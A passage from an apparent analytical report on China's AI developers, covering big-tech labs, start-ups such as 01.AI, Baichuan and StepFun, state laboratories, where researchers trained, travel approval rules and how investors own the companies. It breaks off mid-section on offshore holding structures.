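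Tencent released HY 2.0, with 406 billion parameters, twelve days before it announced Yao's appointment. Hy3 preview, released in April 2026 after the team had rebuilt its training systems, is a better guide to his work. It has open weights and 295 billion parameters, and uses 21 billion of them for each token. It is much smaller than the models Moonshot and Alibaba released later that year, and cheaper to run, which matters because Tencent wants to put AI into a messaging app with more than a billion users.

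Tencent told investors in March 2026 that it had spent about 18 billion yuan ($2.6 billion) on new AI products in 2025 and would at least double that in 2026. Lucia reports that Tencent is also one of the three largest Chinese customers of Seedance, the video model of its rival ByteDance. Tencent has invested in DeepSeek and Moonshot as well. A disappointing Hunyuan model would therefore hurt Tencent less than a disappointing Seed model would hurt ByteDance.

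### Baidu

Robin Li invested in AI earlier than most of his competitors. Baidu opened a deep-learning institute in 2013 and hired the Stanford researcher Andrew Ng as chief scientist in 2014. Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, worked at Baidu's California laboratory. In March 2023 Baidu became the first of China's large internet companies to present a ChatGPT-style chatbot, ERNIE Bot.

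Baidu didn't keep its lead. It charged for its best model while competitors gave theirs away. Li defended this in 2024, arguing that open models would fall further behind closed ones because the owners of closed models could earn money and reinvest it. DeepSeek's open R1 model was a strong counterexample. In February 2025, less than a month after R1 came out, Baidu announced that it would make ERNIE Bot free and publish the weights of its next model family, ERNIE 4.5. It released ten ERNIE 4.5 models that June, the largest with 424 billion parameters.

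But Baidu launched its next flagship model, ERNIE 5.0, in January 2026 without publishing the weights. Baidu says the model has 2.4 trillion parameters. Like Alibaba, it has a cloud business that sells access to its models.

Li reorganised model development in November 2025. Wu Tian runs the department that builds general-purpose models, and Jia Lei, a specialist in speech recognition, runs the one that adapts them to products. Both were long-serving Baidu engineers, and they report to Li. The chief technology officer, Wang Haifeng, previously oversaw the work.

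Baidu said in November 2025 that it had invested more than 100 billion yuan ($14 billion) in AI since releasing ERNIE Bot. This spending is a heavier burden for Baidu than for the other groups. Its advertising revenue fell 18 per cent in the third quarter of 2025 from a year earlier, partly because the company was replacing ad-carrying search results with AI-written answers.

### Huawei

Huawei sells chips to companies whose models compete with its own. Its founder, Ren Zhengfei, is still chief executive, and a small group of senior executives take six-month turns as chair. Huawei splits model development between Huawei Cloud, which sells the Pangu models to industries such as mining and banking, and Noah's Ark Lab, a research lab that Wang Yunhe took over in 2025. Huawei spent 179.7 billion yuan ($25 billion) on research and development in 2024, but that total covers phones, telecoms equipment,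 cars and chips as well as AI.

Pangu is partly a demonstration that Huawei's Ascend chips can train large models. In May 2025 the company described training Pangu Ultra MoE, a 718-billion-parameter model, on about 6,000 Ascend chips, and it later published the weights. A smaller Pangu model caused a dispute that July, when anonymous critics said its parameters looked suspiciously like those of a Qwen model. Noah's Ark Lab denied building on another company's model but said it had used some open-source code.

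Huawei's individual chips are weaker than Nvidia's, so it connects large numbers of them. At the Shanghai conference in July 2026, it showed the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, which links up to 8,192 Ascend chips so they work as one computer. Graylin and colleagues judge that this approach is expensive but workable for training. It does less to lower the cost of running a finished model, because each token still takes more hardware and electricity than it would on better chips. Developers also have to rewrite their software for Ascend.

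Huawei can profit from the AI boom even if few people use Pangu, because every Chinese company that can't buy enough Nvidia chips is a potential customer for Huawei's. But those customers have reason to worry about depending on a competitor. Alibaba and Baidu design their own AI chips, which reduces that dependence and gives them something else to sell.

### How a laboratory inside a group differs from a start-up

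The groups have far more money than the start-ups. The $70 billion that ByteDance considered spending in 2026 is about three times what DeepSeek raised in its two funding rounds, and about 110 times what Zhipu would spend on research in a year at its rate for the first half of 2026. This comparison overstates Seed's advantage, because ByteDance's capital spending also pays for the computers behind TikTok and its cloud business. Still, a group can finance a failed training run from its profits, whereas a start-up may have to explain the failure to investors before it can pay for another.

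Money buys less of an advantage when chips are scarce. Tencent's capital spending fell by 24 per cent year on year in the third quarter of 2025, and management blamed the supply of AI chips. A company's researchers also have to share chips with its products. The chips that run Doubao for its hundreds of millions of users are not available to train ByteDance's next model. This may help explain how Moonshot and DeepSeek got ahead of ByteDance in language models, though both also had fewer products to distract them.

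Start-ups also face pressure to sell, especially Zhipu and MiniMax since they went public. Within a corporate group, the pressure comes from other divisions that want models suited to their own products. Alibaba, for example, launched Qwen Intelligence in September 2026 to put AI agents into other companies' smartphones (Zhang, 2026, *Alibaba Launches Qwen Intelligence to Power Next-Generation Agentic Smartphones*). Doubao now recommends goods and takes orders for ByteDance's shopping business. Such products bring in revenue and useful data, but they take up the time of people who could be working on the next model.

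A group can also use another company's model for a while, as Tencent did when it put DeepSeek's in its Yuanbao chatbot. This weakens the position of the group's own researchers, because the managers who run the chatbot don't have to wait if the laboratory's model is late. The laboratory then has to win back its place in the chatbot. Moonshot or DeepSeek could not rely on another company's model without giving up its main business.

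DeepSeek and Moonshot differ most clearly from the groups in who can overrule the researchers. Their founders lead the research and run the companies, while at the groups, the people who built the models have repeatedly lost control of them. Lin left Alibaba, Zhou Jingren moved to long-term research, and Wu Yonghui lost the top job at Seed. Owners sometimes use their authority to protect research from commercial pressure. Zhang chose to let Seed fall behind for a time instead of distilling, which a laboratory head accountable for the next quarter's rankings might not have dared to do.

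It also means that the head of a lab probably can't hold back a powerful model without the chief executive's support. At Alibaba, Wu oversees both the team that builds Qwen and the businesses that sell it. If his researchers wanted to delay a release for more safety tests, he would have to weigh their concerns against sales.

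## Which other start-ups and state-backed laboratories matter?

In 2024 Chinese investors and journalists talked about "six tigers", the start-ups they thought most likely to become China's OpenAI. Three were Zhipu, MiniMax and Moonshot. Of the other three, 01.AI gave up training the largest models in December 2024, and Baichuan turned to medicine in April 2025. StepFun still trains large general-purpose models and released a strong one in December 2026. The main state-backed laboratories, in Beijing and Shanghai, no longer compete for the top of the rankings, but they publish models and software that companies use, and several company founders and researchers once worked with them.

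### 01.AI gives up the largest models

Kai-Fu Lee worked at Apple and Microsoft, ran Google's Chinese business and founded the investment firm Sinovation Ventures. He started 01.AI in 2023 to build large models, the systems for training them and apps that used them.

In mid-December 2024, 01.AI told its pretraining and infrastructure teams that it would reassign them. By the end of the month Alibaba, a major investor in 01.AI, had offered them jobs, and on 2 January the two companies announced a joint laboratory led by Alibaba. The Chinese outlet 36Kr reported that 01.AI had laid off both teams, according to TechNode's *01.AI refutes rumors of selling teams to Alibaba* (2025). Sources quoted in Yicai Global's *Kai-Fu Lee Denies Report His 01.AI Startup Plans to Sell Pre-Training Team* said Alibaba had agreed a price for a team of about 60, but Kai-Fu Lee denied any sale.

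Lee gave cost as the reason, saying that only the technology giants could afford to train very large models, according to KrASIA's *Kai-Fu Lee sets the record straight on 01.AI’s pivot*. 01.AI planned to keep training models no larger than its existing Yi-Lightning and to improve them by distilling Alibaba's larger ones. But within months it had stopped training its own language models and relied entirely on DeepSeek's, according to The Decoder's *Kai-Fu Lee says OpenAI's Sam Altman probably not sleeping well*. Chinese chief executives had been asking Lee for DeepSeek since late January.

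Lee predicted in Bloomberg's *AI Pioneer Sees Handful of Models Surviving US, China Shakeout* (2025) that only DeepSeek, Alibaba and ByteDance would survive in China. He was too pessimistic, as Moonshot, Zhipu and MiniMax released models in 2026 that ranked among China's best.

01.AI now sells AI systems to governments and large companies, following the model of the US data-analysis company Palantir. Lee does much of the selling himself. He told 虎嗅网 in June 2026 that he had met more than 100 chief executives in a year and that 10 to 15 per cent of approaches led to a contract. One project, a joint venture with the Thai conglomerate CP Group, uses AI on chicken farms. 01.AI took orders worth 500 million yuan in 2025 and over 1.5 billion by May 2026, but its audited revenue for 2025 was only 250 million yuan ($35 million). A critical profile on 虎嗅网 argues that customers buy because of Lee's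 reputation, and that 01.AI has yet to show it can sell its products without him. The company plans to list in Hong Kong in 2027.

### Baichuan turns to medicine

Wang Xiaochuan, who earlier built the search engine Sogou, founded Baichuan in April 2023. In July 2024 Alibaba, Tencent, Xiaomi and others invested in a 5-billion-yuan round that valued the company at 20 billion yuan ($2.8 billion), according to DoNews. Investors valued Moonshot similarly a month later, at $3.3 billion.

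Baichuan dissolved its team serving financial companies on 3 March 2025, according to TechNode's *Chinese AI startup Baichuan shifts focus to core business* (2025). On 10 April, the company's second anniversary, Wang published an open letter committing it to medicine. Its models would help doctors with diagnosis and treatment, and researchers with clinical medicine and epidemiology, according to Bloomberg's *Chinese AI Startup Baichuan Pivots to Health as Rivalry Heats Up* (2025). Wang said Baichuan had taken on too many activities.

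Almost all of Wang's co-founders objected, but he used his veto to overrule them, according to TMTPost. One of them, Ru Liyun, wanted to concentrate on coding, the market that later transformed Zhipu. Ru had left by July 2026, the last of the co-founders to go. Wang told journalists in May that taking a general-purpose model company public would have looked impressive but would not have made him less anxious.

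TMTPost's account relies partly on unnamed former employees, and some of their claims are doubtful. One said that Baichuan's 2024 revenue was far higher than Zhipu's, but the only figure given for Baichuan is API revenue of over 100 million yuan, while Zhipu's prospectus shows total revenue of 312 million yuan that year. The claim may be true of API sales alone.

Baichuan released its latest medical model, M4, with Tsinghua researchers in mid-2026. It came first on HealthBench, an OpenAI benchmark that grades replies in medical conversations against criteria written by doctors. It beat models including GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, according to *百川发布新一代医疗增强大模型 M4* (可, 2026). Good written replies are only weak evidence that patients will do better. More useful evidence may come from hospitals, where Baichuan was testing systems for cancer and children's medicine in July, according to *百川智能WAIC首次展现M4专科能力*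 (第一财经, 2026).

Baichuan's main commercial risk is that general-purpose models overtake its specialised medical model, M4. OpenAI and Anthropic have both released stronger models since M4 came out, and Baichuan, with fewer than 300 staff, is competing with companies that spend far more on training.

### StepFun puts its models into phones and cars

Jiang Daxin, a former Microsoft vice-president, founded StepFun in Shanghai in April 2023. He kept training large models but decided to sell them mainly through other companies' devices. In 2025 he explained that an agent has to understand a user's surroundings and task before it can help, and that phones and cars can supply that information. DoNews adds a commercial reason: software developers who buy access to a model can easily switch to a cheaper one, whereas a phone maker that has built a model into its system cannot.

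StepFun strengthened this strategy in January 2026 by appointing Yin Qi as chairman. Yin co-founded the image-recognition company Megvii and also chairs the listed company Chongqing Afari Technology. He sets StepFun's overall strategy, with a focus on selling models for use in devices, according to Caixin Global's *StepFun raises $717 million outpacing newly listed AI rivals* (2026). Jiang remains chief executive, Zhang Xiangyu is chief scientist and Zhu Yibo is chief technology officer, according to 智东西's *曝阶跃星辰或周一启动港股IPO！估值破800亿元* (2026).

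By the end of 2025, StepFun's models were on more than 42 million devices, and its phone partners included Oppo, Honor and ZTE. City News Service's *StepFun Secures Record 5-Billion-Yuan Funding, Appoints New Chairman* reports that the company expected its models to be in over a million vehicles by the end of 2026, through the carmaker Geely. In July 2026, StepFun introduced its own phone, the STEPX Neo, with an operating system designed for AI agents. The phone competes with those of StepFun's customers, including ZTE, which had invested in the company two months earlier.

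#### Step 5

StepFun released its newest model, Step 5, on 1 December 2026. It has 600 billion parameters, about a fifth as many as Kimi K3, and uses 27 billion of them for each token. It scored 40 on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, the highest of any model known to have fewer than a trillion parameters, according to 第一财经's *阶跃Step 5正式发布！万亿参数以下综合智能全球第一* (2026). The September preview had scored 44, according to 凤凰网's *阶跃发布旗舰模型Step 5 Preview* (2026), but the index appears to have changed since, because Faisal's *StepFun Ships Step 5, a 600B-Parameter Model* (2026) gives the preview's score as 29. Faisal also reports that Step 5's weights were not yet available and that, by StepFun's figures, it costs about 36 per cent less per task than the preview.

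Programmers had already been using an early version of the model without knowing who made it. StepFun put it on two coding platforms under the name HungerG, and it reached the top three by weekly use on one of them, OpenCode, according to *阶跃星辰认领匿名模型HungerG，新一代旗舰模型Step 5将发布* (郑, 2026).

StepFun also tested whether the preview could do some of the work of AI researchers. In one 24-hour task, the model rewrote the chip-level code for multi-head latent attention, DeepSeek's memory-saving technique. Its best version ran at 508 trillion operations per second, only 3 per cent faster than Claude Opus 5's version, which ran at 493 trillion. In another, it further trained a small Qwen model and raised its score on a mathematics competition from 53.3 to 60 per cent. These results come from StepFun's own tests.

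#### State investors and the suspended listing

StepFun raised over 20 billion yuan ($3 billion) in two rounds in the first half of 2026. The January investors included state investment companies from Shanghai and Xiamen, according to DealStreetAsia's *China's LLM unicorn StepFun bags $720m in Series B+ round*. Phone and component makers and the Hong Kong government's investment company joined in the May round. In June the main investors proposed a valuation of up to $12 billion for a Hong Kong listing, according to 凤凰网's *阶跃星辰被曝最快今日提交港股IPO申请，估值最高120亿美元* (2026). The top valuation was about 68 times the 1.2 billion yuan in revenue that StepFun expected for 2026.

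On 4 December Reuters reported that StepFun had suspended its listing. Chen Jining, the Communist Party secretary of Shanghai, had fallen from power in a corruption investigation, and regulators were reviewing technology investments he had supported. State shareholders can hurt start-ups abroad, and StepFun's experience suggests that local government backing can also hurt them in China if the officials behind it lose power.

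### Newer developers

Several large companies entered the field as start-ups were leaving it. Xiaomi, which makes phones and cars, develops the MiMo models, one of which tied with Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 as the best open-weight model in April 2026. The delivery company Meituan released LongCat-Flash, an open-weight model with 560 billion parameters, in September 2025. It saves computing power by sending some tokens to "experts" that do no calculation. Both companies can use their models in their own products, so they don't need to recover training costs by selling access.

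### The Beijing and Shanghai laboratories

The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) opened in November 2018 with backing from the Beijing city government and China's science ministry. Participants included Tsinghua and Peking universities and the companies Baidu and Xiaomi. Its first chairman, Zhang Hongjiang, had worked at Microsoft's Beijing research laboratory and run the software company Kingsoft. In early 2024 Huang Tiejun, a Peking University professor, took over as chairman, and Wang Zhongyuan, who had worked at Meituan and the video company Kuaishou, became president.

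BAAI mattered most before ChatGPT, when it brought academics together and gave them enough computing power to train large models. In June 2021 it announced Wu Dao 2.0, which had 1.75 trillion parameters, ten times as many as OpenAI's GPT-3. Tang Jie of Zhipu led the project. He and Yang Zhilin, who founded Moonshot in 2023, co-wrote the original GLM paper, which lists BAAI as an affiliation. Liu Zhiyuan, who like Tang is a Tsinghua professor, also worked on BAAI's language models and co-founded ModelBest, which builds small models for phones and laptops.

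BAAI now concentrates on work that commercial laboratories can build on:

- **Emu3** converts text, images and video into tokens and learns to predict the next one, so a single model can both interpret pictures and create them.
- **The BGE models** turn passages of text into lists of numbers. Passages with similar meanings get similar numbers, which lets a chatbot find relevant documents.
- **FlagOS** is software that helps models run on different makers' chips. It could reduce the work of moving from Nvidia's chips to Chinese ones.

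Shanghai AI Laboratory opened in July 2020 and depends mainly on public money, much of it from the city. Its first director, Tang Xiao'ou, who had founded SenseTime, died in December 2023. Zhou Bowen, who succeeded him in 2024, had led AI research at IBM and the online retailer JD.com, started his own company and become a professor at Tsinghua.

The laboratory's Intern models specialise in science. It built Intern-S1, released in July 2025, by training Alibaba's Qwen3 on another 5 trillion tokens, about half of them from scientific sources. The state laboratory therefore relied on a company for the most expensive stage of training. A larger successor, Intern-S1-Pro, came out in February 2026 with 1 trillion parameters.

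Companies also use the laboratory's work. DeepSeek recommended the laboratory's LMDeploy software as one way to run V3, and developers use its OpenCompass system to compare models. Zhong Yiran worked there on "lightning attention", which uses a fixed-size memory to process long texts with less computation, much as Kimi K3 does. He then joined MiniMax, which used the technique in its MiniMax-01 model in January 2025 but went back to ordinary attention for M2 later that year. The laboratory has also published a risk framework for frontier AI.

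### Why the field narrowed

Start-ups were already worried about training costs in 2024. TMTPost reported a market estimate that a Chinese developer would need at least $40 million to $50 million to match GPT-4. Elon Musk estimated that the chips needed to train GPT-5 would cost over $700 million, roughly what Baichuan raised in its 2024 round. DeepSeek later trained a strong model for much less, although it already had the chips.

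Meanwhile, developers were earning less for each token. DeepSeek's price cut in May 2024 forced the technology groups to respond, and they could absorb the losses more easily than start-ups could. TMTPost reports that Baichuan's API revenue fell far short of its training costs.

Selling to businesses in China did little to help. Lee told 虎嗅网 that these customers tend to choose the lowest bidder, and that many projects end up as a customer-service agent worth a few hundred thousand yuan. At 500,000 yuan each, a start-up would need more than 500 such contracts to bring in the $40 million needed for a GPT-4-level model.

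Free models made the investment even riskier. A pretraining specialist at a large company told TMTPost that start-ups feared spending heavily to match GPT-4, only for OpenAI or a technology group to publish an equally good model. DeepSeek did much the same with R1. But 01.AI's retreat began about five weeks before R1's release, and Baichuan's staff had been arguing about general-purpose models since 2024, so R1 probably hastened a change that costs and low prices had already started.

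All six tigers faced these pressures, so the founders' choices also mattered. In 2024, many in the industry believed that models would become interchangeable and profits would go to applications. TMTPost argues that they underestimated how far a better model could create its own market, as happened with coding. Zhipu and Moonshot kept improving their general-purpose models and were ready when that market grew. But Lee's worry about cost was reasonable, since Zhipu's net loss in the first half of 2026 was still more than twice its revenue.

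## Where do the researchers come from?

Most of the people who build China's leading AI models studied at Chinese universities, and many have never worked abroad. A smaller group came back from US universities and companies, and several of them hold top posts. Since 2026, the Chinese government has reportedly made some of the most senior people ask permission before they travel abroad.

### The main training grounds

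Tsinghua University in Beijing has the most links to these companies. Zhipu's founders and two of Moonshot's came from Tang Jie's laboratory there. StepFun's chairman, Yin Qi, and Tencent's Yao Shunyu studied in the university's "Yao Class", a small, selective computer science course that the Turing Award winner Andrew Yao started in 2005. Luo Fuli, who moved from DeepSeek to Xiaomi, studied at Peking University, and DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, studied at Zhejiang University.

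In *Eight Days in China*, an account of visits to nine Chinese AI developers, White also singles out Tsinghua's AIR laboratory as the centre of a "remarkable talent pipeline". The laboratory's founder, Zhang Ya-Qin, had headed Microsoft's research laboratory in Beijing and then been president of Baidu.

Microsoft opened that laboratory, now called Microsoft Research Asia, in 1998, when China had few other places to do advanced computing research. Kai-Fu Lee of 01.AI was its first director. Jiang Daxin of StepFun, Zhang Hongjiang of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and Tang Xiao'ou, who founded SenseTime, also worked there.

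The Stanford Review's *We Trained China’s AI Researchers* traces early Chinese breakthroughs such as ResNet, a 2015 image-recognition network, to the laboratory. ResNet added shortcuts that carry each layer's input past the layer and add it to the output, which made it possible to train networks with more than a hundred layers. Language models still use these shortcuts, and Moonshot's K3 has a modified version. The four researchers who developed ResNet all earned their doctorates in mainland China or Hong Kong, and one of them, Zhang Xiangyu, is now StepFun's chief scientist. The four did this work in Beijing for an American company, so researchers who have spent their whole careers in China can still owe a lot to a US employer.

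SenseTime played a similar part in the 2010s. Its engineers learned to train neural networks on large numbers of chips, and three of MiniMax's executive directors used to work there.

### What DeepSeek's author lists show

In *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI’s Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, Zegart and Johnston (2025) traced the careers of people credited on DeepSeek's first five main papers, published between January 2024 and January 2025. Of the 223 people credited, 211 had profiles in OpenAlex, a free catalogue of research papers, and 201 of those profiles listed at least one university, company or other institution. A June 2026 update from the Hoover Institution added the papers on V3.2 and V4.

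| | April 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | 5 | 7 |
| Authors | 223 | 356 |
| Authors with known affiliations | 201 | 271 |
| Only ever at Chinese institutions | 111 (55%) | 145 (54%) |
| Any US affiliation | 49 (24%) | 80 (30%) |
| Median citations per author | 249 | 681 |

Most of the US affiliations were brief. In the first study, 31 of the 49 people with a US affiliation had it for only one year, and nine had it for five years or more. Fifty-three authors had links to the Chinese Academy of Sciences, a state research body with many institutes, while 21 had links to Peking University and 16 to Tsinghua.

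These figures are less exact than they look, because many Chinese names become identical when written in Roman letters. OpenAlex acknowledges on its *Disambiguation* page that its catalogue sometimes merges several people into one profile or splits one person across several. Zhao and Chen (2025), in *Accuracy Assessment of OpenAlex and Clarivate Scholar ID with an LLM-Assisted Benchmark*, checked the catalogue against the publications of 900 scholars from each of China, the United States and Europe. In information technology and electronics, profiles contained over 90 per cent of the scholars' papers. But in all three regions, many profiles also contained papers by other people.

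The DeepSeek data show signs of the same problem. They list Pfizer, a cancer centre in Texas and Boston Children's Hospital among the authors' employers. They also show Liang moving back and forth between China and the United States, which doesn't match anything known about his career. The catalogue places 30 of the 201 authors outside China in 2025, although all 30 had recently worked on DeepSeek papers. Some may have left the company, but others are probably namesakes.

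The true share who never left China may be higher than 55 per cent, because merged profiles give people foreign jobs they never had. It may also be lower, because the catalogue records only the institutions printed on papers, so someone who took a degree or a job abroad without publishing would count as never having left.

Author lists also include people who aren't researchers. About a quarter of the people credited on V3 worked only in data labelling, business or compliance. And the lists don't show who still works at DeepSeek, since the R1 paper credited people who had already left.

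Two further conclusions in the Hoover research rest on weaker evidence: that DeepSeek's researchers were more experienced than their reputation suggested, and that those with US ties were the most accomplished. Merging several people's records makes them look like one person with many citations and jobs in many places, which could produce this pattern by itself. In the first study, DeepSeek authors with US ties averaged 101 publications each, an unlikely number for a company that hires mostly recent graduates.

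Two AI researchers, both Tsinghua graduates, are called Yao Shunyu, so a catalogue could mistakenly combine their publications and employers under one person. One worked at OpenAI before joining Tencent. The other, a physicist, moved from Anthropic to Google DeepMind in 2025.

The same problem affects the findings on the 31 people who appear on every paper. Only ten of them had worked solely at Chinese institutions, compared with more than half of all authors, so foreign experience may be more common in DeepSeek's core team than among other staff. But Liang is one of the 31, and he was probably counted as having foreign experience by mistake.

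### More researchers are staying in China

Broader studies track researchers who publish at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Damien Ma and Binyi Yang of Carnegie China, part of a US think tank, traced more than 10,000 authors from the 2025 conference. *China overtakes the US in elite AI talent, Carnegie China finds* (Stan, 2026) reports that 41 per cent worked in China and 34 per cent in the United States. In 2022 the figures were 27 and 46 per cent. The study used career histories that researchers had entered themselves, so people with the same name should be confused less often than in OpenAlex.

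Of the 2025 group, 57 per cent had taken their first degree in China and 41 per cent worked there. So at most 72 per cent of the graduates of Chinese universities (41 divided by 57) worked in China, even if everyone working there had also studied there. In a smaller sample from the 2019 conference, 37 per cent of such graduates worked in China.

Returners account for little of this change. *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025) tracks 100 researchers from the 2019 sample who had studied in China and then worked at US institutions. Six years later, 87 were still at US institutions, ten had gone to China and three were elsewhere. *The returnees* (Liu, 2026) reports that a growing number of AI researchers are going back. That may be true of people who went to the US more recently, but most of China's gain seems to have come from younger researchers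 who never left.

These studies use the word "elite" generously. NeurIPS accepted about a quarter of submissions in 2025 (5,290 of 21,575), according to KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics*. Companies that build frontier models also keep much of their best work secret, so the counts are better evidence about universities than about who can train a model like Kimi K3 or Claude.

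### Hiring and pay

Chinese laboratories give young researchers a lot of responsibility. *The Thirty-Something Coup* (Zhou, 2026), a translated feature from the Chinese outlet LatePost, describes researchers of around 30 who gained power at AI companies before their products had made money. At older internet companies, managers usually had to bring in revenue first. The feature covers Moonshot, Zhipu and Xiaomi's MiMo team, where leaders prefer flat teams and dislike formal management. LatePost argues that they need it anyway, because good management protects researchers' freedom.

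Youth is less of a handicap in this field than in most, because few people anywhere had trained large language models before 2020. DeepSeek's R1 paper lists 194 contributors, only 18 of them as core contributors. Four of those 18 had been the only core contributors to a coding model seven months earlier. A small group therefore seems to have led work that involved many more people.

Top specialists in China can earn 20 million yuan ($3 million) a year, according to ChinaTechNews' *Senior AI Talent Leaves China's Tech Giants in Wave of 100-Plus Moves* (2026). The highest US offers are much larger. Sam Altman said in June 2025 that Meta had offered some OpenAI staff signing bonuses of $100 million, though Meta said he had exaggerated its offers to a few senior people.

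Salaries alone overstate the difference in pay. Stan reports that Chinese AI and chip companies are giving engineers shares to keep them. Start-ups' valuations rose in 2026, so these shares could be worth far more than a higher salary at a large company. Founders can gain even more. The Straits Times' *Why the US is losing Chinese AI stars* (2026) reports that Yang Zhilin turned down Apple and possible research posts at Stanford and MIT. Seven years later, his company was worth about $50 billion.

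### Moves between companies

More than 100 senior engineers and executives left China's large internet companies in the year to November 2026, according to a report by the Chinese outlet Tech Planet, summarised by ChinaTechNews. ByteDance had the most visible losses, and many of the people who left its Seed laboratory went to Tencent. Feng Jiashi, for example, led Seed's research on visual models and now runs Tencent's multimodal team, which works on images and video as well as text. Others started companies or began helping traditional industries use AI.

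A recruiter quoted in the same article said that only about a dozen Chinese companies could still afford to train large models from scratch. Specialists in that work therefore move among the same few employers, bringing their knowledge of what worked to each new job. This probably helps explain why the leading Chinese models have similar designs and scores.

Few researchers have moved from US companies to China, but those who have include prominent figures such as Wu Yonghui, who joined ByteDance, Zhou Hao, who joined Alibaba, and Yao Shunyu, who joined Tencent. US companies also depend on people from China. When Meta set up its Superintelligence Lab in 2025, seven of the 11 founding researchers were Chinese-born, according to Fortune (2025).

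US policy could push more of them to leave. Visa delays and espionage cases that later collapsed made many Chinese researchers feel unwelcome, and the Trump administration has proposed a fee of $103,265 for each new H-1B visa, the usual visa for skilled workers. But researchers who feel uncomfortable don't always go to China. The physicist Yao Shunyu said that Anthropic's hostile statements about China were one reason he left the company, but he chose another US employer.

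### Limits on travel

Bloomberg reported in May 2026 that leading AI staff at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek needed official approval to go abroad. The Taiwanese news site Newtalk notes that China had long applied such rules to nuclear scientists, executives of state companies and some university researchers.

On 28 September Bloomberg reported that the government had extended the requirement to some spouses and children, even for short trips. According to Newtalk's summary of that report, those affected include well-known start-up founders and heads of strategically important companies. The requirement was not a general travel ban, and Bloomberg's sources did not know whether it covered the families of everyone on the list. They expected the list to grow.

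The published rules are narrower than the approval system, which is known from Bloomberg's unnamed sources and reportedly applies to people who have done nothing wrong. China's cabinet, the State Council, issued new exit regulations in July, and they took effect on 15 September. Officials can stop people from leaving if they have broken rules on technology exports and may have endangered China's industrial or technological security. In an AFP report carried by The New Indian Express, *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026), Chong Ja Ian of the National University of Singapore said that the regulations give officials a "wide remit" and that outsiders would learn how China uses them only from actual cases.

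Meta bought Manus, a Chinese-founded maker of AI agents, for $2 billion. The purchase made officials more afraid of losing technology and talent, according to the Ukrainian site InternetUA, citing Bloomberg. Beijing forced Meta to undo the deal, and Manus's founder, Xiao Hong, bought the company back eight months after selling it.

Approval rules can keep senior people from leaving, but they may also discourage others from coming back. A researcher at Google who takes a top job in Beijing might then need permission to attend a conference or visit relatives abroad. Bloomberg suggests that ambitious young researchers may have to decide early in their careers whether to stay in China or leave.

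### Does China still need returners?

China clearly trains enough good researchers to staff its laboratories. It may still need researchers who return from abroad, so it helps to look at who leads the research.

| Laboratory | Research leader | Highest degree from | Work abroad |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Liang Wenfeng | Zhejiang University | None known |
| Moonshot AI | Yang Zhilin | Carnegie Mellon University | Internships at Google and Meta |
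| Zhipu | Tang Jie | Tsinghua University | Short visiting posts |
| MiniMax | Yan Junjie | Chinese Academy of Sciences | None known |
| Alibaba (Qwen language models) | Liu Dayiheng | Sichuan University | None known |
| ByteDance (until December 2026) | Wu Yonghui | University of California, Riverside | Google |
| Tencent | Yao Shunyu | Princeton University | OpenAI |
| StepFun | Zhang Xiangyu | Xi'an Jiaotong University | None known |
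| Xiaomi (MiMo) | Luo Fuli | Peking University | None known |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory | Zhou Bowen | University of Colorado Boulder | IBM |

Six of the ten took their highest degree in China and built their careers there. Their models are about as good as the returners'. For example, the returner Yang's Kimi K3 was only slightly ahead of Zhipu's and DeepSeek's best models on Epoch AI's capability score.

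Of the ten people in Sheehan and Zhuang's sample who went to China, five became professors at leading universities, two founded start-ups and two took leadership roles at large technology companies. Those last four are a large share of such a small group, and ByteDance and Tencent both looked to former employees of US companies when they wanted to catch up.

Returners are probably most valuable for experience that is hard to get at Chinese companies. US laboratories have far more computing power, so their staff have run larger experiments and seen more of what goes wrong at that scale. This doesn't guarantee success. Wu, for example, lost the top job at Seed after a weak year. The experience would also become less valuable if Chinese companies could train models of the same size at home, which depends more on their supply of chips than of graduates.

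## Who owns the companies, and what do investors get?

Founders still run most of China's AI start-ups, even where outsiders, mainly technology groups, venture funds and state bodies, have supplied most of the money. These investors get a share of the company's value and, while it stays private, any protections they can negotiate. In 2026 Chinese regulators restricted how investors can cash out. Young companies registered abroad must now move back to China before they list, and Meta had to give up Manus, a Chinese-founded start-up it had already bought.

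### Where the money comes from

Alibaba and Tencent build their own models but also invest in rivals. Alibaba has invested in Moonshot, MiniMax, Baichuan and 01.AI, and Tencent has invested in DeepSeek, Moonshot, Baichuan and Manus. These stakes are a hedge in case their own models are weak, and they can also bring in customers. Part of Alibaba's 2024 investment in Moonshot was reportedly credit for Alibaba's cloud, so some of the money came back as sales.

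Neither Tencent nor Alibaba appears to have bought control through its investments. Tencent put about 20 billion yuan into DeepSeek over two rounds and got roughly 4 per cent of the company, with no votes. Alibaba has a seat on MiniMax's board, where its director can learn about a competitor's plans but can't outvote Yan Junjie. Alibaba may have more say at Moonshot, where its stake was once about 36 per cent.

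Venture funds such as IDG Capital, HSG and ZhenFund usually have to return money to their own backers within about ten years, so they need a way to sell. Until then they typically hold preferred shares, which protect them if the company does badly. If a fund pays $50 million for 10 per cent of a start-up that later sells for only $100 million, ordinary shares would give it $10 million, but a standard liquidation preference gives it back its $50 million before the founders get anything. Investors in Chinese start-ups often also negotiate vetoes over major decisions and the right to make the company buy back their shares if it hasn't listed by a certain date. These rights normally end when the company lists and the preferred shares become ordinary ones.

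Foreign investors own much more of the older technology groups than of the new start-ups. ByteDance has said that global investment firms own about 60 per cent of it, and Tencent's largest shareholder is the Dutch-listed company Prosus. Since January 2025, US rules have banned many private American investments in Chinese AI developers and required investors to report others.

US investment rules helped to drive Manus out of China, but they make an exception for publicly traded shares. A listing can therefore open a company to American investors who could not have backed it while it was private. *Moonshot's $5bn Hong Kong IPO and the gap in export controls* (Constantin, 2026) points out that Goldman Sachs, Bank of America and Deutsche Bank are working on Moonshot's listing. It also argues that the US restricted chips but left capital alone, which goes too far given the rules' effect on Manus.

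The main national investor is the National Artificial Intelligence Industry Investment Fund, set up in January 2025 with about 60 billion yuan ($8 billion). Cities and provinces invest through companies they own. Shanghai invested in StepFun this way, and several cities invested in Zhipu.

### How an offshore holding company works

Many Chinese start-ups that wanted foreign money put a company in the Cayman Islands at the top of the business. Bankers call the result a "red-chip" structure. It usually takes five steps to build and use:

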